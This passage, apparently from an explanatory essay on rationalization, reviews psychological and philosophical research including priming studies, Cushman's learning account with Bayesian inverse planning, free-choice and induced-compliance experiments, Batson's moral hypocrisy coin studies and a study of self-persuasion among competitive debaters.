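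Parks-Stamm and colleagues asked whether a false explanation would remove the bad feeling. Their first experiment had three steps:

1. The 131 students thought of verbs to go with a list of nouns, after instructions to be either fast or accurate.
2. A screen flashed words such as "compete" and "win", or "cooperate" and "share", at about half of the students for 17 milliseconds at a time. The others read an explicit instruction to compete or to cooperate.
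3. All the students searched for numbers with an imaginary partner in a game whose title called it "cooperative". Working quickly left the partner fewer points to score.

A student primed to compete might wonder why she had rushed ahead of her partner. If the verb task had required speed, she could think she was still in a hurry. Students in this position rated their negative feelings at 1.44 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.35 for those who had practised being accurate.

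A second experiment, with 86 students, found a similar difference, even among students who had no time to reflect before rating their feelings. In a third, 100 students divided ten lottery tickets between themselves and the partner. Among those who cared most about being consistent, students with the speed excuse gave away an average of 2.35 tickets, compared with 3.17 for students without it. Parks-Stamm and colleagues think that people who could explain their behaviour felt less need to make amends.

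But the students did not actually give the explanation. When the researchers asked what they had been trying to do, the answers showed no reliable pattern. In the second experiment, 19% of those with the speed excuse mentioned speed, compared with 33% of those without it. Parks-Stamm and colleagues infer the explanation from the absence of bad feeling, and suggest that people form it too quickly to notice. The statistical results of the first experiment are also mixed. The overall test of the predicted pattern was not significant (p = .12), although narrower comparisons that the researchers had planned in advance were.

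If the interpretation is right, it gives little support to the honest-mistake view. On this interpretation, discomfort prompts the false explanation, and the explanation serves to relieve guilt. When the person doesn't know that it does, the explanation fits the working definition of rationalization.

Yoav Bar-Anan, Timothy Wilson and Ran Hassin asked people directly about their choices and found errors that look more innocent. Participants primed with the goal of earning money tended to choose a game that showed American presidents as they appear on banknotes. Participants learned whether their game was easy or difficult only after choosing it. Those who heard that it was difficult reported liking difficult games more than the others did. The difficulty can't have caused a choice they had already made, and they had little to gain by saying they liked difficult games. In another experiment,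 where the mistake was rather more convenient for the participants, men primed with a romantic goal preferred a course with a female instructor, whatever its subject, and said that the subject had attracted them.

All of these studies assume that priming can activate a goal, but well-known priming experiments have failed when other researchers repeated them. Harris and colleagues (2013), for example, tested twice whether words about achievement improve performance and found no effect either time. A meta-analysis by Weingarten and colleagues (2015) did find an average effect of priming on behaviour of *d* = 0.35, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between primed and unprimed groups. That average may be too high if researchers left their failures unpublished.

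Even if the estimated effect size is accurate, an experimenter would need about 130 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. In Parks-Stamm and colleagues' first experiment, only about 65 students saw the goal-related words, and those students were divided between a competition goal and a cooperation goal. The explanatory-vacuum results are therefore suggestive at best. The findings from the stockings, the photographs and the split-brain cases don't depend on goal priming, so its problems don't affect them.

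### Were the shoppers wrong about their reasons?

In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2015) denies that the stocking study showed anyone giving a false reason. He uses the term *agential reason* for a consideration that a person acts on. The consideration may be false, and the person may have no idea why it struck her as important. His example is Professor Moody, who believes that he grades essays purely on merit. In a bad mood, Moody finds a reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, although on another day he might have found it imaginative. He lowers the grade because the reference seems pedestrian. That is his agential reason, and his mood explains why the reference seemed that way.

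A shopper who says she chose the right-hand stockings for their smoothness may be in the same situation. Suppose their position somehow made them seem smoother, and she chose them because they seemed smoother. She is then wrong about the stockings, since all four pairs are identical, but right about the consideration that moved her. She is also right to deny that position was her reason, because she never considered it. Sandis complains that Nisbett and Wilson switch between asking for people's reasons and asking what influenced them, and suggests that shoppers might have answered differently if asked clearly about influences. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes.

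The objection works only if the pair seemed smooth to the shopper before she chose it. She might instead have reached for the last pair she looked at, and noticed how smooth it was only when the interviewer asked for a reason. Sandis thinks the evidence shows that position and packaging work by changing people's beliefs about the product, but an interview after the choice can't show whether the impression came before the choice or after it. It would help to have shoppers describe each pair before they know they will have to choose.

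Sandis accepts that people sometimes invent reasons when they had none. He thinks this may happen in choice blindness, where participants assume they must have had a reason and supply one. He also discusses Gazzaniga's example of someone who jumps back from a snake before becoming aware of it, and then says, "I jumped because I saw a snake." Sandis thinks the jump was probably not done for a reason, so it can't show that people are generally wrong about their reasons.

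Some actions also have a clear purpose but no definite reason behind them. In an example from *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001), a person runs for the last bus and misses it by a wide margin. She may have been trying to reach the stop in time, or hoping the driver would see her and wait, or she may only have felt dismay and run. If someone asks her afterwards why she ran, she may have to work out the reason as she would a stranger's, and her answer can be honest even if it is wrong.

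Sandis's distinction doesn't rule out that Dana is rationalizing. She may really have acted on the thought that the newspaper man owed her for the wet papers, in which case she reports her agential reason correctly. But on the biased-search view she is still rationalizing, because her wish to keep the $20 made this thought satisfy her.

### When a mistake is an honest one

If people make mistakes about themselves only because they rely on general theories of behaviour, they should believe whichever explanation seems most plausible. They should accept an unflattering explanation as readily as a flattering one when both fit the facts equally well. Mistakes that serve a hidden aim should instead tend to favour the person who makes them.

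Some errors pass this test. Nisbett and Wilson mention interviews in which people with insomnia blamed stress, or even neurosis or chronic anxiety, and overlooked causes such as an overheated room. Calling oneself neurotic is unflattering, and opening a window might have helped. These people seem to have assumed that a serious problem must have a serious cause. But they also overlooked smoking and irregular hours, and someone who does not want to give up cigarettes might find it convenient to blame stress.

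The observers in Nisbett and Wilson's studies had no ratings of their own to defend, yet they made nearly the same mistakes as the participants. This suggests that the participants did not need a motive to go wrong. The evidence is not conclusive, because a whole culture can share a flattering theory of why people act as they do. Most people like to think that shoppers choose for quality, so an observer who says so may be protecting the same good opinion of people, including herself.

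An honest error sometimes benefits the person who makes it by chance, so we have to check whether her errors shift with her interests while the evidence stays the same. If Dana were only applying a mistaken theory about what people may keep, she would also excuse a stranger with the same grievance.

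## The view that rationalization helps people learn from their own actions

An invented reason can be false about the person who gives it and still be true about the world. Dana might say she never buys from the woman across the street because the traffic there is dangerous. If she is really just following the other commuters, she is wrong about her motive. But the traffic may well be dangerous, and saying so may lead her to take more care when she crosses.

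The psychologist Fiery Cushman bases a theory on cases like this in *Rationalization is rational*. He argues that people often do something useful without a reason, then invent and adopt the beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible. Their later reasoning can then use information that previously affected only their behaviour.

### Useful actions without reasons

In Cushman's simplest example, an infant crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct. She doesn't yet believe that heights are dangerous, but that belief would have made pulling back sensible, and she would do well to adopt it. Natural selection favoured the instinct because falls are harmful, so by inventing a reason for what she did, the infant can learn from dangers her ancestors faced.

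Social norms can work in the same way. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafoods, most of which are toxic. Cushman supposes that a mother who merely follows the custom could explain her behaviour by concluding the seafood is dangerous, and then work out that she shouldn't feed it to sick people either. In a commentary published with the article, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer object that most of the mothers told interviewers they already thought the foods were risky. The case therefore doesn't show people obeying a norm without reasons, although the interviews don't show whether the mothers learned of the risk first or inferred it from the custom.

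Habits are harder to reconcile with this view, because the experience that trained a habit should also have taught the person why it works. Cushman answers that people forget, as when someone knows that she liked a restaurant but can't remember anything she ate there. A person may also have a habit that she never broke down into steps. A tennis player who always rushes to the net after serving might explain that she wanted to press her advantage before her opponent recovered, and she can then plan with that goal in mind.

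Cushman argues that rationalization helps these people even though they were already doing the right thing, because instincts and habits are quick but inflexible, whereas a person can apply a belief in new situations. She can also share it with others. "Eat these cookies" is bad advice for a friend with a peanut allergy, but if she says "I eat these because I love the peanuts in them," he knows to avoid them.

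According to Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*, people feel uncomfortable when their actions don't fit their beliefs and desires, and they relieve the discomfort by changing the beliefs or desires. Cushman accepts much of this, but the theory leaves open why such a tendency would have evolved, and his view is meant to explain that. Suppose a man wants a cookie, knows that the cookies are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room. He could remove the conflict by deciding that he never wanted a cookie, or that the cookies are in the living room, but either way he would add a second mistake to the first. Adjusting beliefs to fit actions helps only if actions often contain information that the beliefs lack.

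On Cushman's theory, giving reasons serves an end that the person doesn't know about, making better decisions later. It isn't self-serving in the way Dana's excuses are, since the infant's good opinion of herself doesn't depend on having had a reason to pull back. The case fits the working definition if "truth" means the truth about the action she is explaining. Her invented reason tends to be true about heights, but it isn't an attempt to find out why she really pulled back. Even then, the end may be only an evolved function, like that of the firefly's flash, and not an aim that operates in the infant.

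### Working backwards from an action

Planning starts from beliefs and desires and arrives at an action. *Inverse planning* runs the other way, asking which beliefs and desires would most likely have led to the action. People do this whenever they work out what somebody else is thinking, and Cushman says that rationalizing approximates the same inference applied to oneself. Following earlier researchers, he writes it as a form of Bayes' rule:

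P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The left side is the probability that someone has a certain belief and desire, given what she did. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how likely the action would be for a person with that belief and desire, and the second is how plausible the pair was beforehand. The second term makes implausible explanations less probable. A belief that snakes bite and a belief that they shoot crossbows would explain equally well why a woman recoils from a snake, but she already knows that animals can't use crossbows.

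The infant's case shows how the calculation works, using illustrative numbers. For simplicity, we assume that everyone wants to avoid getting hurt, so only the belief is in doubt.

1. Before she reaches the edge, the infant gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that heights are dangerous.
2. Someone who believed this would pull back with a probability of 0.9. Someone who didn't would pull back with a probability of 0.3, perhaps to fetch a toy.
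3. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the belief and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 against it.
4. The new probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43.

Strictly speaking, this is the probability that a person who pulled back *believed* heights were dangerous. The infant had no such belief, so she would be wrong to take the result as a discovery about herself. She can still safely adopt the belief if her instinct makes her retreat from dangerous places more often than from harmless ones, much as an informed person would. If her instinct made her retreat equally often from both, the calculation would give the same result, but she would have learned nothing about the world.

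Suppose instead that she slid backwards on a polished floor. She was just as likely to slip whether or not heights are dangerous. With a probability of 0.5 in either case, the result is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2. Her belief should not change, because an action caused by chance or somebody else's trick carries no information about the danger. But if she mistakes the slip for a retreat of her own, her belief will still rise to 0.43. Cushman expects people to guard against some errors of this kind. A man who jumps away from a rubber snake will probably decide that his reflex misfired, not that rubber snakes are dangerous.

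Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka raise a further problem, about repetition, in their commentary. They imagine a man who walks his dog along the road, concludes that he must be afraid of the river path, and finds the next day that he has avoided the river again. If he explains each walk separately, he may end up terrified of the river. The same could happen to the infant. If she counts every retreat as new evidence, her estimate rises from 0.43 to 0.69 after the second retreat and 0.87 after the third, although a single instinct produced all three. A person who learns from her own actions therefore needs a way to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

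### Do people adopt the reasons they invent?

Cushman's theory requires a lasting change in what people believe or want, because a story they told once and forgot wouldn't help them reason later. The traditional evidence for such a change comes from *free-choice* experiments, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants chose between two things they had rated about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and then rated them again. They tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Cushman notes that other researchers have found similar effects in monkeys and in people who couldn't remember what they had chosen.

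The economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen set out a statistical objection to this design in 2010. Ratings are rough, so a person rarely likes two items with the same rating exactly equally, and choosing between them shows which one the person already preferred. A second rating will tend to show the same preference, so the chosen item will tend to be rated above the rejected one even if the person's tastes never changed.

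A monkey that has rejected a treat once can be likely to reject it again, even if the first rejection didn't make the monkey like it less. Suppose a monkey picks a red sweet over a blue one, and the experimenter then offers it the blue sweet or a green one. Three orders of preference fit its first choice: red-green-blue, red-blue-green and green-red-blue. Green beats blue in two of the three, so if all the orders were equally likely to begin with, the monkey should pick green two-thirds of the time without any change in its preferences.

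As the article and its commentaries describe, Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided this problem in 2010 by taking the choice away from the participants. People rated how happy they would be to visit holiday destinations, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers then paired destinations that a person had rated the same, such as Greece and Thailand. They asked the person to click on one of two nonsense words, saying that the words hid the destinations' names and that the click would express an unconscious decision. In fact, the researchers assigned the "chosen" destination at random, so it could not reflect earlier preferences. People still came to like the assigned destination slightly more.

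The change was very small, between 0.06 and 0.08 of a point. Tom Stafford, in a commentary arguing that psychologists have exaggerated the evidence, calculates this as a shift of about 1%. Brehm's effect was larger, at about 0.9 on an 8-point scale, but it is open to Chen and Risen's objection. Dahl and Waltzer add that ratings of 5.00 and 5.08 express practically the same attitude, and that Sharot's participants never had to give a reason for the change. Sharot's experiment therefore shows at most that a supposed choice can alter a preference, not that people invented a reason and then adopted it.

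Cushman replies that these experiments are bound to produce weak effects because researchers, to rule out other explanations, arrange for people to act at random or unwisely, and people have nothing to learn from such actions. Sharot's participants may have half realized that their "decision" was a matter of luck, as the infant might realize that she had slipped. A traveller who feels strongly drawn to Greece while reading brochures could learn more by asking herself why.

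That is a fair explanation of why the effect is small, but it isn't evidence for the theory, because the results would look the same if rationalization were weak everywhere. A better test would measure whether people change their beliefs more after actions that carry information than after actions that don't.

*Induced-compliance* experiments, in which people say or write something they don't believe, raise a related difficulty. The best known is Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment with the boring task. In many later versions, participants write an essay against their own opinion. Some are led to feel that they chose to write it, while others follow an instruction. Those who feel they chose are supposed to change their opinions more.

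In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, in which 39 laboratories tested 4,898 people. Attitudes did not differ significantly between participants who felt they had chosen to write against their own opinion and those who were instructed to. Writing against one's own opinion did change attitudes compared with writing a neutral essay.

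This result is hard to reconcile with dissonance theory and with the idea that people infer their opinions from what they have done. An instruction already explains why someone wrote the essay, so she should learn less from having written it than someone who felt free to refuse. Perhaps the writers just found some of their own arguments convincing.

Other studies give clearer evidence that people keep using a reason they invented. Warren Tierney and Eric Luis Uhlmann describe an experiment in which participants judged whether to sacrifice some people to save others. The victims' race affected which general moral principle participants endorsed. Participants then applied the same principle to a second case, even though the victims' race was different. The principle had begun to influence their judgement, as Cushman's theory requires, but they had adopted it because of a racial bias.

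Wim De Neys reports a case in which people find a correct explanation for an answer they already had. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but some see at once that it costs 5. Many of those who see this can't explain why until they have had time to think. This supports the claim that looking for reasons afterwards can improve a person's understanding, though their thinking looks more like the mathematician's search for a proof than like Dana's excuses.

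### Can the theory explain Dana's excuses?

In their commentary, Ellis and Schwitzgebel accept that Cushman may have described one kind of rationalization, but deny that it is the typical kind. Dana makes her excuses before she walks off with the money, and she might have given it back if she had found none. She is also defending a judgement about what is fair, whereas Cushman's theory is about explaining past behaviour. Ellis and Schwitzgebel doubt that the theory can be extended to her case. They also worry that by stressing the benefits, Cushman makes it easy to overlook how often people rationalize to do something selfish or harmful.

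Cushman concedes much of this, and agrees that people often rationalize before they act. Someone who habitually chooses cake may tell herself that she has eaten enough already, and then that it's Lisa's birthday and Lisa would be disappointed if she refused a slice. He also adopts a distinction from another commentator, Tomer Ullman, between *self-serving* rationalization, which flatters or excuses the person, and *self-benefitting* rationalization, which improves her later reasoning. He says that he put the two in needless competition by using one word for both, and leaves open whether they have separate mechanisms or a single one that serves both purposes.

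The formula shows why Dana's excuses count as self-serving. She would be about equally likely to want to keep the $20 whether or not keeping it was fair, so her impulse is not evidence about fairness and shouldn't change her opinion. The infant's retreat was informative because natural selection had linked it to danger, but Dana's wish for money has no such link to what she owes the newspaper man.

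The same reasoning applies to an experiment that Jake Quilty-Dunn cites, in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. People eat beef because they like it, and would probably like it just as much if cows had rich emotional lives. Quilty-Dunn thinks such changes in belief protect a person's belief that she is good and competent. He points to an older study in which people who had chosen to give someone electric shocks came to like that person less, unless the researchers had first lowered the participants' self-esteem. If the participants had only been drawing conclusions from their actions, it is hard to see why their self-esteem should have mattered.

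Ullman raises a similar difficulty. If people explain their own actions the same way they explain other people's, they should reach similar conclusions about both. Yet a student who didn't study for a test blames the dull material, and says that a classmate who didn't study is lazy. Cushman's distinction allows for this, but the theory then covers only some rationalizations, and one needs a way to tell which ones.

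Many of the harmful cases involve groups. Jay Van Bavel and colleagues argue that people sometimes hold a belief because it keeps them in good standing with their group, even if it is false. Before the 2012 American election, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to expect fraud. After Barack Obama won, Republicans were more likely to believe fraud had occurred. A belief like this may well benefit the person who holds it by making her popular with her allies, but she learns nothing from it about how the votes were counted.

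Cushman agrees that rationalization can help hold a group together, and counts most such cases as self-serving. He is more receptive to commentators who say it helps people cooperate and communicate, since colleagues can work together more easily if they can state their goals. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier don't accept that the social and individual accounts are so easily reconciled. They argue that if people rationalized to improve their own decisions, it should make little difference whether anyone was watching, but in some experiments people were less likely to feel dissonance and justify themselves when they had acted in private.

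Cushman claims only that rationalization is beneficial on average, and his critics question that too. Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg point out that neither evolution nor culture has had time to produce good instincts about pensions, and that people save for retirement only once. Someone who saves little because her older colleagues do may invent a respectable reason for it, without noticing that her colleagues have a more generous pension plan. Even if rationalization benefited our distant ancestors, nobody has measured whether it still benefits people.

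### Liking what one has chosen

A simpler argument for changing one's preferences after a choice doesn't depend on instincts or evolution. Suppose a traveller can't decide between Thailand and Greece because she isn't sure whether she cares more about food or ruins. If food matters more to her, Thailand is worth 10 and Greece 8. If ruins matter more, the values are reversed. While she is undecided, each is worth 9 to her on average. Once she has booked Thailand, she might as well come to care more about food, since her holiday will then be worth 10. She loses nothing by caring less about ruins, because she isn't going to see any.

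The argument holds only when the options were close, the choice is hard to reverse, and the person's existing values left the matter open. If she can still change her booking, or will face the same choice next year, she may do better to keep an open mind. The argument also justifies changing preferences, but not beliefs. Cushman says people become more confident in a horse after betting on it, but their confidence doesn't improve the horse's chances and may tempt them to bet more. Dana can't use the argument either, because deciding to care less about honesty would not make the money hers.

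### Is the invented reason a fiction?

Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction" because it credits people with beliefs and desires that played no part in what they did. The philosopher Adina Roskies thinks this description is unstable. Once the infant has adopted the belief that heights are dangerous, that belief can help cause her next retreat. If she then uses it to explain the retreat, her explanation is at least partly true. The more people rationalize, the more often they will act on beliefs they adopted earlier, and the less fictional their explanations will be.

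The philosophers Walter Veit, Daniel Dennett and their colleagues question whether there is a clear line between having a belief and merely behaving as if one had it. Dennett thinks that anything has beliefs if its behaviour can be reliably predicted by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. An infant who reliably avoids drops therefore already has a thin sort of belief about them. Veit and colleagues suggest that rationalizing turns thin beliefs into explicit opinions, which people can put into words and commit themselves to. The rationalization is then false about the mechanism that moved the infant but accurate about how she behaves.

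Some commentators suspect that beliefs and desires are only a convenient way of describing behaviour. If so, it is unclear how rationalizing could improve them. Cushman replies that people really do reason. One can predict a thermostat by saying that it "wants" the room to be warm, but it doesn't represent what would happen if it acted differently. Experiments indicate that people learn how actions lead to results, compare the likely results of their options, and choose partly on that basis. The beliefs people invent when they rationalize can improve this process by giving them better premises to reason from.

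The reply shows that rationalization has something to improve, but it doesn't remove Roskies's difficulty. Cushman could accept her point and keep most of his view. An explanation may be false when a person first gives it and become true because she then lives by it. Asking for her reasons can therefore change them, so an observer who wants to know what originally moved her will have to look at what she did before anyone asked.

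## How a hidden aim can be inferred from behaviour

When Dana thinks of the wet newspapers, the thought doesn't show what brought it to mind. It may have come to her because it let her feel innocent, or she may honestly believe that customers can make up for bad papers by keeping extra change. The five views disagree about whether giving the explanation serves an aim of Dana's and whether she is unaware of that aim.

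On the hidden-aim view, a person's explanation serves an end without her knowing it. On the biased-search view, she doesn't notice her bias, which need not serve any end, as with Mitchell's dislike of Kant's prose. If she is half pretending, her explanation does serve an end, and she knows more than she notices while she is talking. If she is honestly mistaken about herself, it serves no hidden end. On the learning view, her explanation helps her make better decisions later, although this may be only an evolved function.

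Nobody can observe an aim directly, but an experimenter can change what people stand to gain from an explanation and see whether the explanation changes too. The table gives predictions for three such changes. These predictions follow from the views as described so far, though not all supporters of those views have committed to them.

| View | Remove the benefit | Remove the handy excuse | Make honesty pay |
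|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | She stops making excuses | She finds another excuse, or gives up the act if she can't | She becomes more accurate if the payment matters more to her than the benefit |
| Biased search | She stops if the benefit caused the bias, and otherwise carries on | She finds another excuse, or stays confident without one | Little changes, because she already thinks she is objective |
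| Half pretending | She stops pretending | She tries another story, but a thin one is harder to keep up | She drops the pretence at once |
| Honest mistake | She makes the same mistake | She gives the next most plausible explanation, flattering or not | Little changes, because she doesn't know any better |
| Learning from one's actions | She still looks for a reason for what she did | She adopts the next most plausible belief | Little changes, unless she can gather better evidence |

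### When the excuse disappears

In *Avoidance of the Handicapped* (1979), Melvin Snyder and colleagues looked for a motive that few people would admit to. Each participant chose whether to watch a film next to a stranger who appeared to be disabled or next to one who didn't. For some participants, the same film was playing in both places, so they had no respectable reason to avoid the disabled stranger. For the others, the two films were different, and the researchers varied which film was playing next to which stranger.

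A little over half of the participants sat with the disabled stranger when the films were the same, but fewer than one in five did when the films were different. Anyone in the second group who sat away from the stranger could have said that he preferred the other film, and he might have been right. But a taste for one of the films can't explain what the group did, because the researchers switched which film was shown where the stranger sat.

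People avoided the stranger only when a second film gave them an excuse to sit elsewhere. It is hard to see this as an honest mistake, because someone who was wrong about why she chose a seat would not need an excuse. The result fits a hidden aim better. It would also fit a biased search, in which the wish to avoid the stranger made the other film seem more appealing. However, some participants may have known what they were doing and hidden it only from the experimenter. The groups were also small, so the proportions are rough.

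Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner varied the excuse in a different way in their 2002 admissions experiment. Prejudiced participants marked Black applicants down when the applicants' credentials were mixed, which left room for a respectable reason, but not when they were uniformly strong. Prejudiced participants also tended to rank as most important whichever qualification a Black applicant was weaker in, while participants who scored low on prejudice didn't.

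Schwitzgebel and Ellis presume that most of the prejudiced participants would deny being prejudiced. They suggest that many wanted to justify a low assessment they had already made. This would fit either a hidden aim or a biased search.

Bem's theory offers a more innocent explanation of the rankings. A participant who has just given an applicant a low rating, and sees that his test scores are low, might infer that she must care a lot about test scores. Prejudice would have produced the rating, but her mistake about herself would be an honest one. An experimenter could check this by asking participants for their rankings before they see any applicants. If they then rated applicants by the standard they had announced, and their ratings no longer showed prejudice, that would suggest they had needed the freedom to choose their standard afterwards.

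### A coin that nobody checks

In the experiments of *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), Daniel Batson and colleagues asked each participant to assign one task to himself and another to someone else. One task came with a chance to win something and the other was dull. When the researchers said nothing about morality, 16 of 20 participants took the better task, but only one of the 20 said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

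In a second study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. A fair coin would favour at least nine people out of ten only about 1% of the time (11/1,024), so some of them had almost certainly ignored the result. About five of the ten should have won fairly, so roughly four lost and took the better task anyway, though the numbers don't show which participants did so.

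In a third study, participants could accept a task assignment made by the experimenter, and they were significantly more likely to do so when it gave them the better task. "I let the experimenter decide" is an equally good reason whichever task a person gets, but participants seem to have found it more appealing when they benefited.

People who wanted only the better task could have taken it without flipping the coin. Batson concluded that many people want to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires, a motive he calls *moral hypocrisy*. Someone who wants to appear moral has a reason both to flip the coin and to ignore the result, while neither greed nor fairness alone would explain both. But a liar can also want to appear moral, so the experiments don't show whether these people were deceiving themselves.

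Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways people might look moral to themselves. They might misperceive what they did as moral, or they might avoid comparing it with their moral standards. The evidence favoured avoidance. In one study, some participants faced a mirror while deciding who would get the better task. Mirrors tend to make people compare themselves with their standards, and those who flipped a coin in front of one took the better task only about half the time. The mirror didn't change the tasks or take away the coin, so the result suggests that participants without a mirror had avoided looking closely at what they were doing. But a mirror may also make people feel watched, which would restrain someone who was knowingly lying.

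Participants who took the better task after flipping the coin also rated their action as more moral than did those who took it without flipping. In *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* (2002), Batson, Thompson and Chen tested whether people who had won the flip fairly had raised the average, and found no support for this. They also found no support for the idea that people falsified the result because they weren't thinking about social standards. People who ignored the result seem to have still taken some credit for flipping the coin, at least when filling in a questionnaire.

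By contrast, *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* takes two findings from three studies, with 256 participants in total, as signs that hypocrites don't deceive themselves. The studies used a *dictator game*, in which one person divides money between herself and someone who has no say. First, people were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide only if they could fudge the result. Second, hypocrisy was associated with valuing conformity, which suggests that hypocrites care how they look to others.

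If someone refuses a coin she can't fudge, that is good evidence that she wanted the money, but not that she knew this was why she refused. A hidden aim would also steer her away from such a coin, and she might explain her refusal to herself in some other way, for instance by saying that chance is a poor way to divide money. This weakens the argument that someone who had fooled herself into believing that she was fair should have accepted any fair coin.

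People may also flip a coin sincerely, hoping to win the better task with a clear conscience, and rationalize ignoring the result only after they lose, perhaps by deciding that they tossed the coin badly. They would be like Dana, who had no plan to keep anyone's money until it was in her hand. This would explain why people bother to flip. It fits the dictator game less well, because people who hoped to win fairly could have accepted the coin that they couldn't fudge.

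Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, says that a hypocrite fully succeeds only by deceiving himself, and that he and his colleagues have also found evidence of this self-deception. The mirror result is perhaps the best evidence of it. Overall, the coin experiments give much stronger evidence that people have the aim than that they are unaware of it.

### Arguing for a side chosen at random

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where debaters openly try to win. The organizers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion, and the teams have 15 minutes to prepare without doing any research. People outside such tournaments mostly argue for what they already believe, but because these debaters are given a side at random, any difference in belief between the two sides must come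 from the assignment or from what followed it.

One motion was that the house "regrets" the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. A figure above 35% would help the side arguing for the motion. Debaters also estimated the chance that teams on a given side would win most of the debates in the other rooms, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Finally, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

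Before the debaters knew the motions, the two sides had the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by 7 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that helped it. They also differed by 6 points in how they rated each side's chances of winning in other debates. The effect on donations was too small to distinguish from chance before the debate, but there was a small effect afterwards. An hour of listening to the other side did little to close the gaps, which were then about 5 points for facts and 8 for chances of winning. Neither change was statistically reliable.

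The calculation with Dana's ten memories showed that a one-sided search does little harm to somebody who knows about it and allows for it. The debaters knew that they had been assigned their side at random and had just spent 15 minutes building a case for it, but they didn't fully allow for this. On average, they had thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimated that this imbalance accounted for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. This is decent support for the biased-search view, but much of the shift must have another source, such as a tendency to overrate the arguments on one's own side.

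The result is awkward for the view that people learn from their own actions, because being told to oppose a motion gives a debater no information about its merits. Bem's theory has a similar difficulty, since an onlooker who knew that sides were drawn at random would infer nothing about a debater's opinions from the side she took.

At the two online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues also gave debaters a better chance of winning a prize if their estimates were accurate. The prize was €5 for some questions and €50 for others. The gap in factual beliefs was no smaller with the large prize (8.1 points) than with the small one (7.5 points), although D'Cruz expects people who are half pretending to drop the pretence when the stakes are high. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, which might be a real effect or chance.

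The larger prize was a weaker incentive than it sounds. Under the payment rule, a debater who believed the probability was 50% but reported 57% would lower her chance of winning by only about half a percentage point. With a €50 prize, that would cost her about 25 cents on average, even if the researchers were certain to pay out on that question. A debater who was enjoying her role might not give it up for so little. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that debaters drop their convictions as soon as honesty pays anything, but it hardly tests what they would do for a sum they cared about. Dana's imaginary panel, which would cost her $1,000, would be a much better test.

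Von Hippel and Trivers would expect debaters who believe their own case to win more often, since sincere speakers are more convincing. Debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to suit the side they drew got slightly better marks from the judges, but the evidence is weak. Schwardmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether debaters persuade themselves in order to persuade others or self-persuasion is only a by-product of preparing one side. One could test this by asking some debaters to prepare a case and telling them from the start that they will never present it. If their beliefs shifted as much as those of debaters who expected to present, the by-product explanation would be more plausible.

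Debaters with more than the median years of experience shifted their factual beliefs less than half as much as the others did, but their confidence shifted by about the same amount. Judges at the online tournaments, who knew the debating world well, predicted the average shift in confidence almost exactly (7.7 points, against an actual 7.2) and overestimated the shift in factual beliefs. So people in this community expect the bias in others and show it themselves. A debater can know that she wants to win and still not notice that this biases her estimate of a survey result.

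The shifts in the field were also modest. Averaged over the three measures, they were about a fifth of the average effect in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues compared. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that researchers may have published mainly the successful laboratory studies, or chosen topics that left plenty of room for bias. The same might be true of the small experiments with films and coins.

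### When people run out of reasons

In Haidt's moral dumbfounding interviews about the brother and sister, the interviewer tries to remove every reason people give for their judgement, not just one. When people stay confident anyway, Haidt takes this as a sign that their judgement was never based on those reasons.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis extend the argument to people who don't run out of reasons. If some people search for justifications in this way and find none, others presumably search in the same way but quickly find one that is good enough, so they look perfectly reasonable. If this is right, dumbfounded participants are useful because they reveal a process that observers usually can't detect.

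Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that participants had reasons which the experimenters discounted. Many did not believe that the couple's night together would do no harm. When such a participant brings up damage to the relationship a second time, she is repeating a worry that the story didn't resolve for her, not inventing an excuse. Other participants think that sex between siblings is wrong in itself. An interviewer may not count this as a reason, but many people's moral reasoning ends with a principle of this kind, and people don't usually call someone dumbfounded for saying that cruelty is just wrong.

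On this reading, the participants stay confident because their real grounds still hold. Counterfactual Test A would mistakenly flag them, much as it does people who are sure that organ theft is wrong.

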